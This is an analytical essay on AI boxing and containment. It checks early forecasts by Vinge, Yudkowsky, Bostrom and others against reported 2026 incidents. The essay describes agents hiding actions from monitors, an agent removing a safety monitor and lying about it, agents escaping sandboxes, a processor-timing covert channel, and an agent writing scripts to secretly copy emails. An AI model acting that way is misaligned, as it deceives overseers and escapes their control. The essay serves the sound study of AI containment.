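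Other evidence about the monitors was discouraging. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. The Vanguard USA also mentions a disclosure, reported the day before, that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it.

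The attacking agents also found a way to communicate without a network. Two agents on separate virtual machines shared a processor, and one could change how quickly the other's data loaded. They exchanged test secrets by timing these delays. This is a modern form of the last leak on Lampson's list. The channel does not lead to the internet, but it could let agents share discoveries as they did in July. OpenAI added checks for signs that agents were trying to collaborate.

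OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, repeats the rule for "live" internet access and describes the layers that support it: sandboxes, virtual machines, and barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors all internal use of models with tools.

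The system is supposed to stop the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. That would be much faster than the two and a half hours in September. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the instruction, and nobody gave one in June.

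The rule covers training. Once a model goes to employees or customers, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes another case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist injected instructions. Training a model offline does not directly protect against such behaviour once the model handles real email.

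### The scientists' letter

In October, AI and security researchers published an open letter asking for much wider isolation. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories when the letter launched. dpa-AFX later counted 463 from 34 countries, and Infocom counted 499. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook.

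The signatories asked organisations to adopt strong containment immediately and to "initially default to air gapping" any model capable of cyberattacks. They also wanted an international body to set standards for connecting such models safely. Developers would have to report to this body every security incident caused by a containment failure, and it would eventually publish the reports.

The letter's demand for an air gap covers organisations that develop, deploy and test these models, though some press accounts present it as a demand about testing. Read literally, it could take products such as Codex offline until the new body had agreed on standards. OpenAI's rule requires much less, since it applies to training and does not affect customers' connections. Even for training, an air gap may be burdensome. The Vanguard USA reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, expected heavy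 overheads from air-gapping AI data centres.

The best argument for accepting such drawbacks is that other defences may take too long. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* estimated in August that making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably would probably take years, while models' abilities were improving much faster. An air gap can work even if the software has flaws, as long as nobody leaves a cable connected. Five of the nine cases in the table began with that sort of mistake.

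Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signatories calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They wanted better containment and more research into making models predictable, and argued that voluntary promises were insufficient. Six American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, but it had no means of enforcement.

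Officials responded cautiously to the letter. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology at the European Commission, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided enough protection, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a separate idea for an international council on technological stability. The US government opposed binding rules that might slow innovation.

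Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, called the incidents engineering failures and denied that they were evidence of an existential threat. He has a good case on the misconfigured tests, and even the July breach did limited damage. But his objection to the letter is weaker than it seems, because the case for an air gap does not depend on any view about existential threats. Hugging Face would have benefited equally from a disconnected test whether the agents were dangerous in some deeper sense or only badly contained.

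## What early writers forecast about developers, checked against practice

The scientists' letter asked developers to disconnect models that they had chosen to connect. As Yudkowsky remembers it, sceptics used to assure him that nobody would be foolish enough to make such a connection. Separating what people predicted from what they recommended helps show whether he remembers correctly and whether anyone foresaw what developers would do.

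Events can disprove a forecast that developers will keep an advanced AI offline. Developers can ignore advice to keep it offline without showing that the advice was bad. The claim that an AI will get out even if developers keep it offline is conditional, and nobody can test it until somebody boxes the sort of machine it describes. People who expect every box to fail might still expect developers to build one, and people who recommend an air gap might doubt that anyone will use it.

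Most of the boxing literature consists of advice and conditional claims. Chalmers recommended starting in virtual worlds, Yampolskiy wrote a protocol for asking safe questions, and Babcock and colleagues listed requirements for a container. Cohen and colleagues proved how their agent would eventually behave if somebody could build it and seal the room. Drexler claimed that if people confine superhuman machines, they can use the results safely. Armstrong's claim in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that oracles are strictly safer than general AIs does not predict which one developers would build.

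### Forecasts from 1993 to 2002

In one of the earliest forecasts about developers, Vinge wrote that competition would favour machines without strict built-in safety rules. His argument about physical confinement was conditional, since it relied on the example of a prisoner who thinks much faster than its captors. Competition would presumably also discourage boxes that made machines less useful, but Vinge did not make that argument.

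Vinge's forecast is also hard to check. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and customers still buy them. But nobody has built a machine with rules strict enough to be safe in his sense, so no such machine has competed with a freer one. The best evidence for his view is that OpenAI had to switch off some safeguards to measure its models' hacking skills.

Vinge also forecast that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that a law or custom against any advance would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Developers' behaviour in 2026 fits this forecast so far, since OpenAI stopped some of its training after serious incidents and then resumed. This is a weak test, though, because no government had forbidden the work.

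Vinge recommended research projects that would connect people and computers more closely. One was to use the worldwide internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought was already advancing faster than anything else on his list. He also worried that decision-support programs were "too focussed on systems that are oracular", and wanted users to guide the program as well as receive its answers. These were proposals for people and computers to think together, not forecasts about boxing. But when a Codex customer corrects the agent's work and approves its next step, the arrangement is much closer to what Vinge suggested than to anyone's design for an oracle.

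In October 2000, Dan doubted that a liberal democracy would keep a begging AI locked up, because he expected sympathy to weaken the box. Developers did connect their models, but the models had not begged for anything.

Colin Hales went further in July 2002, when he declined Yudkowsky's bet. He thought an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky replied that he mostly agreed. He expected people to keep arguing for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or for boxing the AI after it had learned from the outside world. But he considered these arguments moot if somebody could clearly demonstrate that people cannot keep the AI in.

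Replying to Yudkowsky the same day, Hales argued that the box was unrealistic because an AI that started life in a "sensory lockup" had little hope of becoming useful and would learn mainly about isolation and deprivation. He compared this to learning what sex is like by reading a dictionary. He thought a friendly AI had to be out of the box from the first day and learn niceness from contact with people. Unlike Vinge, he based his forecast on how machines learn rather than on competition.

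Hales was about half right. Language models did need enormous exposure to people, but they got it by reading, which taught them much more than Hales expected. ChatGPT could hold a conversation at its launch, almost four months before it had any web access of its own. Developers could therefore have given a model a great deal of knowledge about people while tightly limiting what it could do, and connecting it to the internet was a separate decision.

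Yudkowsky's expectation about the debate has held up well. People kept arguing for larger boxes, and in 2026 hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking for air gaps. But OpenAI now does the reverse of the second arrangement he mentioned. It trains its most advanced models offline, and the models it releases get outside connections afterwards.

### Forecasts, a scenario and advice from 2010 to 2019

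Chalmers's expectation in 2010 that people would move beyond question-answering machines came true. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling more autonomous systems.

Babcock and colleagues made a more informative forecast in 2016 because they included a rough limit on cost. They predicted that responsible teams would accept containment that kept costs within the same order of magnitude. OpenAI later accepted 20% extra computing for monitoring, far less than the tenfold increase that would exceed this limit. But it adopted this monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company, so a cost within the limit was apparently not enough to make it act earlier.

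Bostrom described developers who use a sandbox and then open it. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, he imagined AI systems gradually taking over trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Accidents happen, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic, and investigators blame the AI's poor judgement. As the systems become smarter, they cause fewer accidents, so people conclude that a smarter AI is a safer one.

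Some researchers in the story then test a general AI in a sandbox, and its behaviour inspires more confidence as they make it more intelligent. By this time, large industries depend on the technology, earlier warnings have repeatedly proved wrong, and scientists have built careers on the work. The researchers let the AI out. It cooperated only while it was weak, and once strong enough it begins to pursue its own aims, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

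Bostrom told the story to show how reassuring evidence could mislead people, so it is closer to a conditional claim than to a forecast. Developers did loosen restrictions as their products proved useful, but they often gave a different reason for feeling safe than the researchers in the story. Those researchers trust their AI because it is capable and well behaved, whereas OpenAI relied largely on what WebGPT and GPT-4 could not do.

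Weakness is probably the better reason to consider a model safe, because a model that cannot write a working attack is harmless in that respect whatever its goals. But Bostrom noted that an AI might malfunction in a reassuring way so that engineers would draw the wrong lesson. The argument from weakness also stops holding as models improve.

The events of 2026 departed further from Bostrom's story. The sandbox tests went badly, and OpenAI paused some of its training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bostrom had listed the huge investment in AI as one reason why nobody would pull back at the last moment. That investment did not prevent these delays, although they were short compared with the time OpenAI had spent developing the models.

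Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) advised developers to build an oracle with no internet access and restricted answers, instead of a general-purpose agent, if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away. Developers built agents with internet access. They could reply that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, so the condition never applied. This makes the advice easy to evade, since people may be sure of the date only after it has passed. The letter Russell signed in 2026 avoids this problem by calling for isolation when a model can carry out cyberattacks, a capability testers can measure.

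By 2023, some people thought developers had broken a norm of isolating AI systems. *The case for halting AI development*, a summary of an interview with the physicist Max Tegmark, lists giving the most advanced systems internet access among violations of reasonable safety norms, and cites Bing Chat and AutoGPT as examples. It also lists teaching AI systems to write code, which researchers had advised against. Tegmark's complaint is evidence that people had given this advice, but not that anyone had expected developers to follow it.

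### Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the debate

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that sceptics fifteen years earlier used to object that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom. The sceptics thought anyone building an advanced AI would surely lock it in a physical and digital box and let it deal only with highly trained gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares say modern laboratories are instead making every effort to connect their AIs to the internet.

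They name no sceptic and cite no text from the time. Their notes document more recent practice, including a 2024 study that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks for connecting language models to other programs. Nineteen of them let an attacker run code remotely. The study is good evidence that connected AI software was insecure, but it isn't evidence of what anyone said in 2010.

The closest match in the early record comes from Yudkowsky, who in July 2002 mentioned people who had told him they would keep an AI boxed until it convinced them that it was safe. They were describing their own plans, and he did not report that they had predicted what every developer would do. They may well have assumed that other sensible people would act the same way, since a plan to box AI does little good if most developers ignore it. That makes the sceptics in the supplement believable, particularly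 if they made the objection in conversation, but a dated quotation from one of them would be much stronger evidence.

Other texts of the period fit this account less well. Drexler, Chalmers and Armstrong described what people could or should do. Hales expected the AI to be unconfined from the beginning, and Yudkowsky mostly agreed with him. The sceptics' view may have been common around 2010, but at least one person who did not share Yudkowsky's worries about AI had opposed it eight years earlier.

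Anyone who thought of a superintelligence as an extremely dangerous program could reasonably have expected its developers to isolate it, because isolation was normal practice in a neighbouring field. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that technology firms had kept their sandboxes off the internet for a generation, so that the malware or mobile apps inside could not do damage elsewhere. The comparison fails because AI companies make money from what their models do for customers, whereas analysts only want to learn what a piece of malware does.

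Yudkowsky and Soares remember answering the sceptics by arguing that a completely sealed AI would be safe but useless. Dan had made this argument in 2000 and Chalmers made it in 2010, which supports their recollection on this point. In the 2002 exchanges, though, Yudkowsky mostly argued that the AI would persuade someone to release it.

His memory of the games also conflicts with the record. In a footnote to *If Anyone Builds It*, he recalls betting someone "their $20 against my $0", winning, and receiving the money. In 2002, he staked the money and the other player staked nothing. Perhaps he was thinking of his later games for thousands of dollars. The mistake is small, but it is a reason to want a written source for the rest of the story.

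Yudkowsky and Soares are too kind to developers when they write that the computers used to train AIs are online but the AIs themselves do not get internet access during training. OpenAI trained WebGPT with a live browser in 2021, and it was announcing a change when it barred its most advanced models from the internet during training in October 2026.

The supplement also forecasts that developers won't keep AI in a box, because giving it access to email and the web is profitable and a cautious company would lose control of the future to a more reckless one. Even if they did, it argues, the box would not work. If a boxed AI can speak only to a woman called Alice, and she builds inventions for it that she does not understand, then the AI can act on the world through her. This argument is strong for inventions such as a cancer drug. It is weaker for a mathematical proof, which Alice can check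 with a simple program before she relies on it.

### The forecasts and the record

The table gives the main statements with the date on which their authors made them. Drexler's is the version that Vinge reported.

| Statement | Date | Type | Practice to 2025 | Practice in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: if people confine superhuman machines, they can use the results safely | 1986 | Conditional | No superhuman machine to confine | Weaker agents got out of sandboxes | Untested |
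| Vinge: competition will favour machines without strict safety rules | 1993 | Forecast | Developers competed to add tools and web access | Some added controls after breaches, then resumed training | Plausible, but no strict machine to compare |
| Dan: a liberal democracy will not keep a begging AI locked up | 2000 | Forecast | Developers connected models that had not begged | Products stayed connected | Right result, wrong reason |
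| Hales: an AI able to argue its way out will never be in a box | 2002 | Forecast | Anyone could talk to ChatGPT; some training was offline | OpenAI moved its most advanced training offline | Right about products, wrong about training |
| Yudkowsky: people will keep arguing for larger boxes | 2002 | Forecast | Babcock and colleagues and Russell did | Hundreds of researchers asked for air gaps | Right |
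| Yudkowsky: if people box a transhuman AI, it will talk its way out | 2002 | Conditional | No such AI | No such AI | Untested |
| Chalmers: people will move on from question-answering machines | 2010 | Forecast | Developers sold agents | Developers sold stronger agents | Right |
| Bostrom: good sandbox results could lead researchers to free a dangerous AI | 2014 | Conditional | Developers connected models they thought too weak to be dangerous | Bad results delayed training and a release | Partly matched; treacherous turn untested |
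| Babcock and colleagues: responsible teams will accept moderately costly containment | 2016 | Forecast | Commercial sandboxes with few restrictions | OpenAI accepted 20% more computing for monitoring | Right, but only after a serious breach |
| Russell: build an offline oracle if superintelligence is a decade away | 2019 | Advice | Developers built connected agents | They continued to | Not followed |
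| If Anyone Builds It: developers will not keep AI in a box | 2025 | Forecast | Products were connected | Training moved offline; products stayed connected | Right about products |

The table overrepresents forecasts relative to the literature because it leaves out most of the designs and protocols. It also favours people who doubted that boxing would happen or would work. The sceptics whom Yudkowsky and Soares remember would have had the worst record in the table, at least on products, but they are left out because each row needs a name and a date.

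### Whether models up to 2025 are a fair test

The early writers were arguing about superintelligence, and ChatGPT was not superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject visions of AI as a separate species or a potentially superintelligent entity. They offer "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. If they are right about current AI, a company that connected a chatbot to the internet in 2023 did not ignore the early advice about superintelligence.

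This is a good objection to treating the record up to 2025 as conclusive. But decisions about weak models affect what happens to strong ones, because customers come to depend on a connection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023), a commentary on the new ChatGPT plugins, warned that everyone could get into "very bad habits". GPT-4's release had already fallen short of the standard of evidence that Nakano and colleagues proposed for more capable models.

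Events the following year gave some support to each side. When models became capable of serious cyberattacks, OpenAI and Anthropic limited the models' internet access during training, as one would expect if developers had earlier allowed more access because their models were weak. But both companies kept their products online. If developers treat a superintelligence the way they treated their strongest models in 2026, they will confine it during training and then sell access to it over the internet.

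### Whether a failed box counts as an attempt

Developers did isolate some systems. Codex worked offline for its first 18 days, and Claude had no internet access while Anthropic taught it to use a computer. Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* describes the sandbox OpenAI used for the July 2026 test as secure and without internet access. OpenAI said Irregular's tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet", but a mistake had left them connected.

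A developer's intention to isolate a model should count as evidence about whether developers would try confinement, but not about whether it would hold. Hales's forecast was about whether they would try, so a sandbox that leaked is as much evidence against it as one that held. The same leak is weak evidence against Drexler's claim, which depended on confinement working. Schneier concluded from the breach that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. His claim is also about whether confinement works when developers try it, and one leaking sandbox gives it only limited support, because OpenAI had connected that sandbox to a flawed package service and ignored its own alarms.

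The reason for isolation also matters, because a company that keeps a hacking test offline may be following the practice of malware analysts without considering that a model might try to escape. Insurance Journal reported in August 2026, weeks after the breaches, that specialists were debating whether to connect their test environments to the internet. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argued that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat (TNW, 2026). A test without real websites could easily make a model look less dangerous than it is.

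Lahav had a stake in the answer, as TNW pointed out, because his company's own mistakes had let models get online during tests. His argument still has some merit, and it extends the old conflict between safety and usefulness to the tests themselves. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said that models were already being tested on the internet whether anyone intended it or not. This is true of some tests, but accidental access is a poor reason to stop restricting access. OpenAI's October rule was a compromise, since it allowed some connected tests.

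### Choice, persuasion and customers

In the AI-box games, a gatekeeper starts out determined not to release the AI, then changes their mind. Developers wanted to connect their models to the internet from the start, so the games did little to predict how models would get online. Vinge's point about competition and Chalmers's point about usefulness were better predictors.

Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to this in *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that people often mistake their argument for a claim about manipulating paranoid gatekeepers. They mean that any channel useful enough to be worth having is also dangerous. Yudkowsky could also point out that he mostly agreed with Hales in 2002. But he called the size of the box moot if somebody could show that people can't keep the AI in, and showing that would not establish whether developers will try. He became famous for that argument,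 although he had made the better forecast in a two-sentence reply on a mailing list.

What happened counts as persuasion only in a loose sense. Chalmers imagined an AI that described the lives it would save if people released it. A chatbot that works well also gives its makers a reason to expand it, even if the model intends nothing of the kind. But the same is true of any useful product, so this has little to do with a machine arguing for its freedom.

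It is also unclear who made the choice, since, as Mowshowitz pointed out, customers could already connect GPT-4 to almost anything through the API. On this view, plugins changed little, and a forecast about developers' intentions could miss most of what their models were doing. Mowshowitz still thought that plugins added to the risk, because they made connections much easier to build and use, and because OpenAI had trained the model to recognise when to call a plugin, which outsiders could not easily do. He missed the point about training at first, and corrected himself after reading an account of how one plugin worked.

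He also wondered how long OpenAI would keep its browser limited to requests that fetch pages. About 28 months passed before OpenAI released an agent that could fill in forms. That is much longer than the 18 days Codex spent offline, but the browser limit had mattered less from the start because other companies' plugins could get around it.

### Forecasts that fit any outcome

The forecasts that developers would box AI and that they wouldn't can both look right in hindsight. Codex, for example, has both a sandbox and internet access. Reading the forecasts strictly does not help much, because a single offline training run refutes Hales, who wrote "never", and a single careless developer refutes the remembered sceptics, who said "anyone".

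More precise forecasts would have been easy to score. Someone in 2010 could have predicted that a leading developer would sell an agent with internet access by the end of 2025, and that a leading developer would bar its most advanced models from the live internet during training by the end of 2026. Both happened, and anyone who had given each a high probability in 2010 would deserve a lot of credit. The general forecast is so hard to score because the same company can connect one model to the internet and isolate another, or do both to one model at different times.

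A vague forecast can still be useful if it gives the right reason. Vinge named competition and Babcock and colleagues named cost, and both reasons helped explain decisions that these writers could not have described in detail. Dan's forecast has a clearer outcome but is less useful, because sympathy for a begging machine would not have helped anyone predict plugins.

### Whether the argument against boxing discouraged developers

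Forecasts about developers can also affect what they do. A reader commenting on *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* suggested that optimists had originally wanted to box dangerous AI but decided not to bother after Yudkowsky convinced them boxing would fail. The reader asked whether OpenAI would have been slower to connect GPT-4 if people worried about AI had campaigned for boxing, and complained that "no one ever said" it needed to happen.

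The complaint is wrong as stated, because Babcock and colleagues had called for a container before any testing began, and Russell had recommended an offline oracle. But it may be right about the priorities of people who thought boxing could not hold a superintelligence. The same reader had proposed training an AI on data that contained nothing about people or computers, keeping it in a sandbox, and selling the art and games it made. Others had replied that this would gain a little time at most, since it would not work for the most intelligent machines. Another reader objected to dismissing all imperfect safeguards, because they could slow an AI down or give people a warning.

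There is little evidence that such dismissals influenced the companies. OpenAI and Microsoft cited usefulness, revenue and the weakness of the early models as reasons for connecting their models. A third reader thought that AI companies would probably have resisted boxing anyway, because they wanted the most capable systems they could get. The events of 2026 suggest that this resistance had limits, but that they were reached only after attacks on real companies.
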